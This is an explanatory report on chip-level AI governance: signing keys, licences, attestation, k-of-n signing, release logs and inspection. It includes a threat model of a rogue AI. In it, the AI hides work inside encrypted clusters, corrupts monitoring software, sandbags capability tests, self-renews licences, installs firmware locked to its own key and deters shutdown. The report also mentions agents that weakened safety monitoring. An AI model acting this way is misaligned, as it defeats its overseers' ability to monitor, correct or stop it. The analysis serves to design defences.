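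An AI monitoring body might know where every large cluster was and how much training each developer had done. A government could trust the body and still want to steal this information, to learn how far its rivals had got or where to sabotage them. It might also want the body's keys, to approve its own forbidden work. Staff with access to the information or the keys would become targets for bribery and threats.

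A body that only checked attestations would have less to steal, because it would need only the chip makers' public keys. A thief could read its records or tamper with its list of approved software, but couldn't sign licences or firmware. If the body also issued licences, a thief might be able to sign those too.

The Board considered the loss of a key especially serious when nobody knows how it happened, because the victim can't tell whether it has fixed the weakness. A monitoring body in Microsoft's position might have to doubt every licence issued in the seven years since it created the key, and any member that wanted to leave the agreement would then have a credible excuse.

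## What could a rogue AI do with the keys or a hardened cluster?

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and operators reject. It might have a more basic reason than a human thief or insider to want the root keys, because they control the chips it runs on.

ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. This shows that agents sometimes exceed their permissions, but not that they have lasting aims of their own. Any account of how a rogue AI would use trusted hardware is therefore an inference from how the hardware works.

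What a rogue AI could do depends largely on where it starts. It might already be running inside a hardened cluster, a group of AI chips protected by encryption, attestation and tamper response against both outsiders and the cluster's own operators. It might be able to use signing credentials, or it might be outside and need a way in.

### When the AI is already inside

Suppose a developer trains a model that behaves well in tests but has aims nobody has noticed. The developer adds it to the approved list and runs it on a hardened cluster rented from a cloud company. Attestation establishes only which software is running, so the verifier correctly confirms that this is the approved model and that nobody has tampered with it, but can't tell from this whether the model is safe.

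In the flexHEG design, the chips could also test a model and refuse to continue training it if its dangerous abilities exceeded a limit. But Petrie and colleagues call it a very difficult open problem to make such tests work on a model that someone has trained to underperform on them. A model that deliberately underperformed without being trained to would presumably cause the same problem.

Encryption then hides the model's work from the cloud company. If the model spent a tenth of its time looking for ways to copy itself elsewhere, the company would see encrypted memory, power consumption and the volume of network traffic, all of which might look normal.

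Even people with access to the protected machine lose some of their tools for monitoring the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's profiler, which normally records what a GPU is doing over time, turns off GPU tracing in confidential mode so that the traces can't leak protected data. To time individual commands, they had to switch on the GPU's debug mode, which a careful verifier would reject.

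The developer still has a big advantage over the cloud company, because it chose the software and can build in a monitor that records whatever the model does, without encryption getting in the way. But if the model broke into the monitoring software after launch, the measurement would not change, and nobody outside the machine could see that the records were false.

The hardware would hinder investigators who became suspicious. If they tried to open a flexHEG enclosure, it would wipe its keys and perhaps destroy the chip, just as it would if a thief tried. Sealed storage would also hinder them, because the TPM won't release the disk key to a clean operating system. To read the disk, they would have to run the suspect software again or find a recovery key stored elsewhere.

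This hardening protects the AI's secrets much better than its ability to keep running. If an enclosure destroys its chip, whatever was running on the chip stops too. Since nobody can trigger the tamper response remotely, a rogue AI could not use it to destroy the evidence across a whole data centre, though it might get much the same result by deleting the encryption keys for its own files. The hardening therefore does little to hinder operators who only want to stop the AI. It is a bigger obstacle if they need to know what the AI was doing, or whether it has already sent a copy of itself elsewhere.

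### When the AI can sign

An agent that prepares firmware updates might have permission to submit them for signing, and one that handles customers' renewals might be able to issue operating licences. Like a human insider, such an agent would not need to see the secret key.

If chips need licences that expire, an issuer that discovers a rogue AI running on them can refuse the next renewal. But if the AI can use the issuer's signing system, it can renew the licences itself and keep the chips running.

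The AI might not need signing access. If the issuer automatically renews licences for any cluster whose records look satisfactory, the AI only has to keep them looking that way. The licence would then stop only an AI that the issuer already suspected.

Cutting off the AI's access to the signing system would not cancel the licences it had already signed. An hour of access could give the AI ten years of operation on a chip that accepts any expiry date, but would give it about a month on a chip that accepts only one 30-day licence at a time.

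Access to the firmware key would be worse. The AI could install firmware that leaves out the licence check, or that accepts future updates only if they are signed with a key the AI generated. In the second case, people who recovered the old signing key could not use it to update those chips.

Petrie considers an attacker who destroys every copy of the licence key, which would permanently disable all the chips. A rogue AI that depended on those chips would disable itself, so it would have little reason to do this unless it had first bypassed the licence check on its own chips. It could then shut down everyone else's, including any its developers were using to investigate it.

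Companies usually require one person to write an update and another to approve it. This rule could protect much less if they gave both jobs to AI, because two copies of the same model may well share the same hidden aims.

### When the AI is outside

Hardening would help defenders against a model that had escaped from its developer, because the model would need somewhere to run. Petrie and colleagues propose that chips encrypt a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, before the weights leave the chip, so that only particular approved chips can decrypt them. A thief who copied the encrypted file couldn't use it, and neither could a model that had smuggled out a copy of itself. Operating licences would make stolen chips useless to the model. If it tried to get into an approved cluster, it would face the same encryption and signature checks as a human attacker.

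The defence works only on hardware that has these protections, though, and an escaped model could look for chips without them, which include most of today's chips. If it had money and a convincing false identity, it might also rent a confidential cloud service, which would hide its work from the cloud company. Customers normally use attestation to check the machine, and the cloud company learns what they are running only if it makes that a condition of the rental. Such a condition would help to keep out rogue AIs, but every honest customer would lose some privacy.

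### Turning the machines off

Even with the root keys, a rogue AI couldn't run chips without electricity. Petrie calls direct physical control of data centres the most straightforward way to govern AI, and a data centre's operators can exercise that control in several ways.

| Lever | Effect on the AI | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Stops every chip | Someone must also disconnect batteries and generators |
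| Cooling | Makes the chips overheat, slow down and shut off | Slower, and may damage the equipment |
| Network | Stops the AI from acting elsewhere or receiving licences | The AI keeps running until its licences expire |
| Site access | Lets people operate the other levers by hand | Guards or a hostile operator may keep them out |

Cutting the power would work especially well against an AI running on chips with Petrie's proposed security blocks, which lose their usage allowance at every restart. An outage of a few seconds would erase even a month's accumulated allowance. The AI could then run on those chips again only if someone, or software still running elsewhere, obtained new licences.

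These measures work best for one building whose owner wants to use them. If copies of the AI were running in 40 data centres in 12 countries, the owners would have to act at nearly the same time, or a surviving copy might spread back to the sites that had restarted. Petrie notes that economic pressures and strategic interests often put powerful chips in places with little oversight. Someone trying to stop the AI might not know where all the chips were.

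A state might also protect the AI because it found the AI useful or did not believe foreign warnings about it. Petrie and colleagues suggest an arrangement that could make this problem harder to resolve. To reassure a rival that feared being left behind, a leading developer could install its model on chips in the rival's territory. The rival would get "irrevocable private black box access", while the developer could be confident that nobody would copy the model or remove its safeguards. This is a reasonable way to share the benefits of a safe model, but if the developer later discovered the model was misaligned, the developer couldn't withdraw it and the host government couldn't examine it. The host could still cut the power, but might suspect the developer had invented the danger to take back an advantage.

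The third difficulty is that if hospitals and payment systems relied on the model, stopping it would harm people immediately, whereas the danger from leaving it on might be uncertain. If an AI that wanted to survive could make people hesitate for this reason, it would not have to disable the power switch. Encryption makes the choice harder because an operator who can't tell which copies are misbehaving may have to stop them all, and will have less evidence to justify doing so.

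### Working out a key without stealing it

An AI might also obtain a secret key by calculating it from the public key. Signatures are secure only because this calculation would take far too long. Cryptanalysis is the search for a faster method. An AI that found one would not need to enter a building, bribe an employee or use the HSM. The rightful holder would still have the key and would see nothing unusual in the logs.

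AI models have begun to make real progress in cryptanalysis. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography.

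The attack halves HAWK's effective key size, so its designers would have to double the key size to restore the original security. For the smallest version, the attack cuts the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, or from about 585 years to less than five minutes at a billion steps a second. Attacks on the larger versions remain impractical, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

Anthropic also reported an attack on a version of AES, the most widely used encryption method, that was weakened from 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. The full method is unaffected. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, and until then no one could vouch for the result.

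In November Anthropic released results on lattices, grids of points in many dimensions. Two US standards meant to withstand quantum computers depend on hard problems about lattices. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on an encryption key, and ML-DSA produces signatures, so ML-DSA is the one that matters for root keys. Anthropic's new quantum algorithm attacks lattices with the kind of internal structure that both standards use. If n is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed, the time it needs grows roughly like

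n^(c · log n)

where c is a constant. For very large n, this grows much more slowly than an exponential.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA don't use very large n. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), explains that both standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components. Against even their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. It is vastly slower than attacks that cryptographers already knew about and considered impractical. The standards are therefore not broken. CIRG expects the attack to improve, but can't yet tell whether the improvements will threaten the standards. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), has also assessed Anthropic's results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards.

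Separately, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in certain algorithms that internet security relies on. Patching one product therefore won't remove them. The companies did not name the algorithms, but they said that moving to the post-quantum standards would avoid the weaknesses. Those standards replace older methods for key exchange and signatures, such as RSA and ECDSA, so the affected algorithms are probably among these, though that is a guess based on the recommended remedy.

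In the HAWK and AES projects, researchers gave the model the problem and published its answer. Nobody has reported an AI that broke a cryptographic scheme for its own purposes, but it is a plausible inference that a rogue AI with the same ability could look for weaknesses in the signatures that restrain it and not disclose what it found. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards on their internal and commercial models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

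### Keys that nobody can replace

The newsletter qtonicquantum reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the attack became public, having known about the attack since June. A manufacturer can't withdraw a verification key that it has built into a million chips.

In its advice of 2 December to organisations that run national security systems, the NSA (2026) warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the fixed components that a chip uses to check everything else, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Some equipment may need replacing. Keenan Skelly, a security executive, says in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) that patches can't move such equipment to post-quantum cryptography.

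In the main version of Petrie's off-switch, the issuer's fixed public key is an ECDSA key, so anyone who learned to calculate ECDSA secret keys could license those chips indefinitely. Petrie suggests giving different batches of chips different keys, which would limit the damage from a theft. Separate keys would help much less against cryptanalysis, since anyone who could calculate one key with little computation could calculate the others too.

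Mixing several kinds of security block, as he suggests, is better protection. Forged ECDSA licences would unlock only the blocks that use ECDSA, and the rest would keep spoiling the chip's calculations. The kind that uses no cryptography would hold 10,000 secret random bits, which the issuer would also know, and each licence would have to supply the 50 bits that the block specified. After about 100 licences over five years, an eavesdropper might know half the bits. Forging another licence would then require guessing about 25 bits. This could take up to 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one attempt a second. The disadvantage is that the chip and the issuer both hold a secret that someone could steal.

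Manufacturers could also build ML-DSA into new chips. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that some systems have begun to use it to sign software and certificates. But a chip may stay in use for years, and CIRG expects attacks on the mathematics behind ML-DSA to improve. CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. A chip could require signatures from two such schemes on every update, so that a forger would have to break both. CIRG also recommends making each scheme quick to replace, but a key fixed in silicon prevents this.

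Some chips let firmware change the verification key or the signature method. These chips check the replacement using the old method, so the update protects a chip only if it's installed before anyone has broken that method. Once the method is broken, the chip can't distinguish the manufacturer's new key from an attacker's, and whoever installs theirs first can lock out the other. The manufacturer can't know how long it has, because an attacker who had broken the old method would have good reason to keep the break secret.

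## Which designs limit a key holder's power?

The obvious way to limit a key holder's power is to require several holders to agree. Designers can also restrict what a signature can authorise, make every signature public, or build chips whose keys control less. All of these have drawbacks, and a design that restrains a government may help a rogue AI.

### Requiring several signatures

Under k-of-n signing, n parties each have their own secret key, and a change takes effect only if at least k of them sign it. Petrie and Aarne describe the procedure for flexHEG, the proposed AI chip with a built-in guarantee processor. The processor stores every signer's public key. When an update arrives, it hashes the file and checks the signatures one by one, ignoring duplicates and signatures from anyone not on its list. It accepts the update only if it finds at least k valid signatures.

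Suppose there are five signers, and each has a 5% chance of capture, whether by theft, bribery or a government order. If these captures are independent and the rule is 3-of-5, the chance that an attacker gets at least three signers is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or 0.12%. (The 10 is the number of ways to choose three signers from five.) With a single signer the chance would be 5%, about 43 times as high.

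But captured signers can also refuse to sign. If three of the five refuse, the other two can't change anything, not even to repair a security hole. Raising k makes it harder to force a change and easier to block one:

| Signatures required, out of five | Chance that an attacker can force a change | Chance that an attacker can block all changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
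| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

The best k depends on what the signature is for. A malicious firmware update is usually worse than a delayed one, which favours a high k. With an operating licence, the owner mainly fears a refusal, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough. All of them would then have to refuse before anyone's chips stopped. But a rogue AI that wanted to keep its chips running would need to capture only one signer, and in this example it would have more than a one in five chance of doing so (top row of the table). A 3-of-5 rule would hold both risks to 0.12%, but no single k is best against both a government that wants to stop chips and an AI that wants to keep them running, because lowering one risk raises the other.

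The calculation also depends heavily on the signers being independent of one another. If all five keep their keys in the same model of hardware security module, and there is a 1% chance that someone finds a way to break into that model, the risk under the 3-of-5 rule rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Five agencies that answer to one president offer little more protection against that president than one agency would, as with Clipper. If five organisations use copies of the same AI model to review updates, they may all approve the same bad update. If all five signers use the same signature scheme, anyone who learns to calculate secret keys from public ones gets all five secret keys. Using signers in different countries, with different suppliers and signature schemes based on different mathematics, would be safer but slower and more expensive.

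Gomes compares multi-party signing to the locks on nuclear weapons that require several authorised people to agree. States would probably bargain hard over who gets a key. In one version of flexHEG, states would have different numbers of votes, and some multinational companies might also negotiate votes. Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to insist on enough votes to block a change, since the others could otherwise combine against it. But if every member has a veto, the one least worried about AI decides how strict the rules can be. States might accept being outvoted if none of them could predict who would be in the minority.

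Petrie and Aarne would let the threshold depend on the type of update. Replacing the whole system might require a large majority, while adjusting a number within a fixed range might require a smaller one. An update could also change the list of signers or the threshold itself. This is useful when a signer loses its key, but it is the most dangerous kind of update. A coalition that controlled three keys for a day could sign a new rule under which only its own signatures counted. Changes to the signing rule should therefore require more signatures than any other update.

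### Extending a deadline without signing twice

Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of signers, such as a majority, extend flexHEG's existing rules, so that no one state can hold everyone's chips hostage. But the smaller the number, the easier it is for those signers to secretly keep using rules that everyone has agreed to replace.

As a technical remedy, they suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs. If a state had signed new rules for April to June, the processor would refuse to sign an extension of the old rules for the same months. They leave the details to further research. The remedy works only if the state has never had a copy of its key outside the device, so other states would have to witness the key's creation.

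### Rights that no update can remove

Several signers can still agree on something oppressive. A baseline ruleset, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights, would give owners some protection. It would set the minimum range of work that a chip always allows, and a chip whose licence expired would fall back to that minimum instead of locking.

Petrie and colleagues propose two kinds of protected work. A chip could allow any computation if it confirmed that it was in a small cluster with too little outgoing bandwidth to work as part of a larger one. This would give up very little control, because criminals could get that much computing power from unrestricted chips. A chip could also allow specific work that authorities had irrevocably signed as safe, such as a common scientific simulation or a particular model run with particular safeguards.

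If the authorities approved the most popular models this way, most of the chips that serve customers could run without a licence, and only developers would need one. A licence issuer would therefore have much less leverage. For example, a hospital abroad could keep using its approved model even if the exporting state refused to renew any licences.

An irrevocable right has the weakness that nobody can correct it. Petrie and colleagues warn that bugs and loopholes in the baseline could not reliably be fixed later, because it would be hard to make owners update it. They also point out that people may not discover how dangerous a model is until long after its release. If an approved model turned out to have hidden aims, the licence issuer could not withdraw its approval, though someone could still stop the model by cutting the power.

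Deciding how much a baseline should allow is also hard. Petrie and Aarne note that a generous baseline leaves little for the rules to govern, while a very limited one is almost the same as none. Aarne and Petrie think baselines are too difficult for early versions of flexHEG but might be added later. They also doubt that a major state would accept being confined to a baseline that kept it out of frontier AI research indefinitely.

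### Rules that only loosen

A ratchet is a guarantee that the rules on a chip can become more permissive but never stricter. The simplest ratchet needs no special hardware. The manufacturer never forces updates, so owners install only those that let them do more. Even someone who had captured every signing key could not impose an off-switch or a reporting requirement on chips already sold.

However, owners could also ignore security fixes, and governments could not respond to a danger they discovered later. A ratchet therefore makes most sense if the first rules are strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine that after a serious accident, states might ban all computing jobs above a moderate size and then add exceptions as they learned what was safe. But as training methods improved, smaller jobs could become dangerous too, and the ratchet would prevent anyone from lowering the limit.

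A ratchet does not protect against someone who seizes the signing keys and wants looser rules, because it allows rules to be loosened. A rogue AI with those keys would probably want to remove restrictions from its own chips, and the ratchet would not prevent this.

David Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEG went further, with rules that would have limited future rules, for example by forbidding any update that made chips report to the authorities. Enforcing this would require a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever update, and a formal language precise enough to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch". The programmers would have to get that layer right the first time. Petrie and colleagues conclude that this is most likely infeasible, at least in early versions. They add that even if it became feasible, the governments writing the rules might not choose to limit their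 own power.

### Public designs and public logs

A key is easiest to misuse when nobody else knows what it has signed. Publishing the design of a chip's security features lets outsiders look for hidden controls. O'Gara and colleagues would publish only how the chip's governance mechanism works, because manufacturers worry about copying and because publishing more might help attackers find weaknesses. Gomes would make the verification method an open standard and let companies patent the hardware that implements it.

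Experts can miss a weakness in a public design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two published American encryption standards. They want designers from rival countries to justify every choice to one another, so that a choice with no good explanation stands out.

Software can also be reproducible, which means that anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file, byte for byte. An outsider can then compare that file's fingerprint with the one in a chip's attestation. This is paired with a release log, a public list of the fingerprints of all approved software. The operator can add entries, but outsiders can detect it if the operator deletes or alters old ones.

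Apple already runs such a log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, not even Apple's staff should be able to see a user's data. Apple promises that users' devices will send data only to servers that attest to publicly listed software (quoted in Willison 2024). Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) announced in June that the system would also run on Google's cloud. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the core requirements remain the same there, on hardware from Nvidia, Intel and Google.

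Suppose a court secretly ordered Apple to sign server software that copied people's requests. Signing it would not be enough, because iPhones send data only to servers whose software is listed in a public log. Apple would have to add the software's fingerprint to that log. Anyone could see the new entry, but nobody could tell from the fingerprint what the software did. In a statement reposted on ComputerBase, Apple says it publishes the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates are already out. The altered software could therefore copy data for up to 90 days before outsiders could examine it, and they might then need weeks to find the change.

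The log would thus create lasting evidence of the misuse without preventing it. That evidence could deter a company that cares about its reputation, or an employee who could go to prison. It would deter a rogue AI much less if the AI needed only a few hours to reach its goal. Apple could let outsiders object in advance by publishing each version weeks before using it, but urgent security fixes would then have to wait too.

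flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critical blog post, objects that Private Cloud Compute has no reproducible build, so outsiders can't confirm that the published source code is what the servers run. This is a real gap, but a smaller one than the post suggests. Apple also publishes the finished software, which researchers can match to the log and take apart, though it is easier to hide a back door there than in source code. A more basic limit is that Apple also writes the iPhone software that consults the log. If it signed an iPhone update that skipped this step, the log would protect nobody who installed it.

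An AI chip would itself have to reject firmware that was not in the log. Petrie and Aarne explain that the log alone isn't enough because a signer can't readily prove that it did not approve an update. It can prove approval by showing the signature, but to rule out some other update it would need evidence from every device that contains its key, and it could not get that from a thief who had copied the key.

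Gomes would also log every licence and every act of enforcement. This would reveal a state that secretly licensed its own projects. It would help a newspaper less if its cloud provider were refused a licence renewal, because a refusal produces no signature to record. To show refusals, the log would also have to include applications.

### Checking the chips themselves

Signatures and logs don't protect against a back door that the manufacturer has hidden in the chip. For states that can't agree on a manufacturer, Aarne and Petrie suggest duplicate guarantee processors, one from each rival bloc. Both would follow the same specification, and everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock. A back door in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other, so countries outside both blocs could trust the device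 as long as they did not think the blocs were colluding.

Doubling the security hardware might raise its cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. The blocs would still have to protect the circuit that compares the two outputs, perhaps by putting one bloc's tamper-proof enclosure inside the other's. The design also lets either bloc lock the device by deliberately making its processor's output differ. With three processors, two matching outputs could override the third. But duplicate processors would not protect against stolen signing keys, even if neither processor was compromised, because both would accept the same correctly signed update.

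Inspectors can also test finished chips at random. If they test 1 chip in 1,000, and someone has put 1,000 bad chips into the supply, the chance of testing at least one of the bad ones is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. With 3,000 bad chips it is 95%, but with 100 it is less than 10%, and with a single bad chip it is 0.1%. Random testing is therefore a good defence against a state that wants to train a large forbidden model, which takes thousands of chips. It is a poor one against a spy who wants to steal a model, because one compromised chip may be enough.

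These figures assume that inspectors recognise a bad chip when they test it. To be certain, they might have to photograph its circuits in great detail, which Aarne and Petrie would do for only some of the sample because it is expensive. If inspectors photographed one in ten of the chips they tested, and only photographs could reveal the fault, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 bad chips would fall from 63% to about 10%.

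Aarne and Petrie therefore add other precautions. Each bloc would have staff in the factory, and someone other than the manufacturer would test the guarantee processors. Customers would receive a random mixture of chips, so a saboteur who produced a bad batch could not arrange to buy it.

### Giving the keys less to control

A government can also limit the keys' power by putting the mechanism in fewer machines. O'Gara and colleagues would monitor only the highest-risk hardware and exempt gaming chips. Fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips made in 2023 were high-end AI chips for data centres, so almost nobody would own a monitored one. They also mention a stricter test that would limit monitoring to cases where the possible harm was so great that punishing someone afterwards would be inadequate.

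This boundary would be hard to maintain. Some customers have already connected large numbers of gaming chips to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms, and better training methods may make cheap chips more dangerous. O'Gara and colleagues recommend reviewing the rules at least once a year. Each review could end controls that are no longer needed, but it could also extend controls to more people's computers.

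The most effective way to limit coercion by a key holder is to build chips that report violations but don't enforce rules. These chips don't need licences or forced updates, because the attestation includes the firmware version and a verifier can reject an old one. Someone who captured the keys could forge reports but could not shut down a data centre remotely. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably the best way to achieve the spirit of Dalrymple's original idea. The drawback is that when a chip reports a violation, people have to stop it by other means.

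Whether such a chip stays harmless depends on its design. Petrie and Aarne recommend placing the guarantee processor directly in the path of the AI chip's data, because an attacker could more easily feed false readings to a processor outside that path. But a processor in the path can also block the data, and new firmware could make it do so. This design therefore gives a verifier the best evidence, but it also gives anyone who captures the firmware key the best chance of turning reporting into enforcement.

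There will also be pressure to make exceptions. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if a state claimed some of its chips had gone missing, verifiably denying those chips operating licences could restore other states' confidence. However, nobody knows in advance which chips will go missing, so every chip would need a licence check, which the issuer could then use against any owner.

With binding commitments, owners lock their own chips into a rule for a fixed time, which avoids giving an outsider this power. Two rival states might each commit for six months and promise to renew two months before the end, so a missed renewal would give the other side two months' warning. Neither would want to go first, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that they take turns committing a small part of their chips. A state could still leave when its commitment ran out, but no one else could change the rules on its chips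 in the meantime.

None of these remedies works equally well against every captor:

| Remedy | Against a state | Against an insider | Against a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-of-n signing | Works unless the state can compel k signers | Strong, since the insider needs accomplices elsewhere | Weak if the signers rely on the same AI or the same mathematics |
| Baseline ruleset | Protects ordinary users from a refused licence | Limits the damage from a lockout | May protect the AI's own work |
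| Ratchet | Prevents new restrictions on chips already sold | Prevents forced updates, but owners may install a bad one voluntarily | No help if the AI wants looser rules |
| Release log | Exposes secret orders, perhaps months late | A good deterrent | Exposes misuse, perhaps too late |
| Duplicate processors | Strong against one bloc's back door, useless if the blocs collude | Stops sabotage at one manufacturer from going unnoticed | Little help against valid signatures |
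| Random inspection | Good against thousands of bad chips, poor against a few | The same | Little help if the AI attacks through software |
| Covering only data-centre AI chips | Keeps personal devices out of reach | Leaves fewer machines to attack | Leaves other chips for the AI to use |
| Reporting without enforcement | Removes the remote off-switch, but the state can punish owners who don't report | Allows forged reports but not a lockout | Gives the AI no off-switch to seize, and its opponents none to use |
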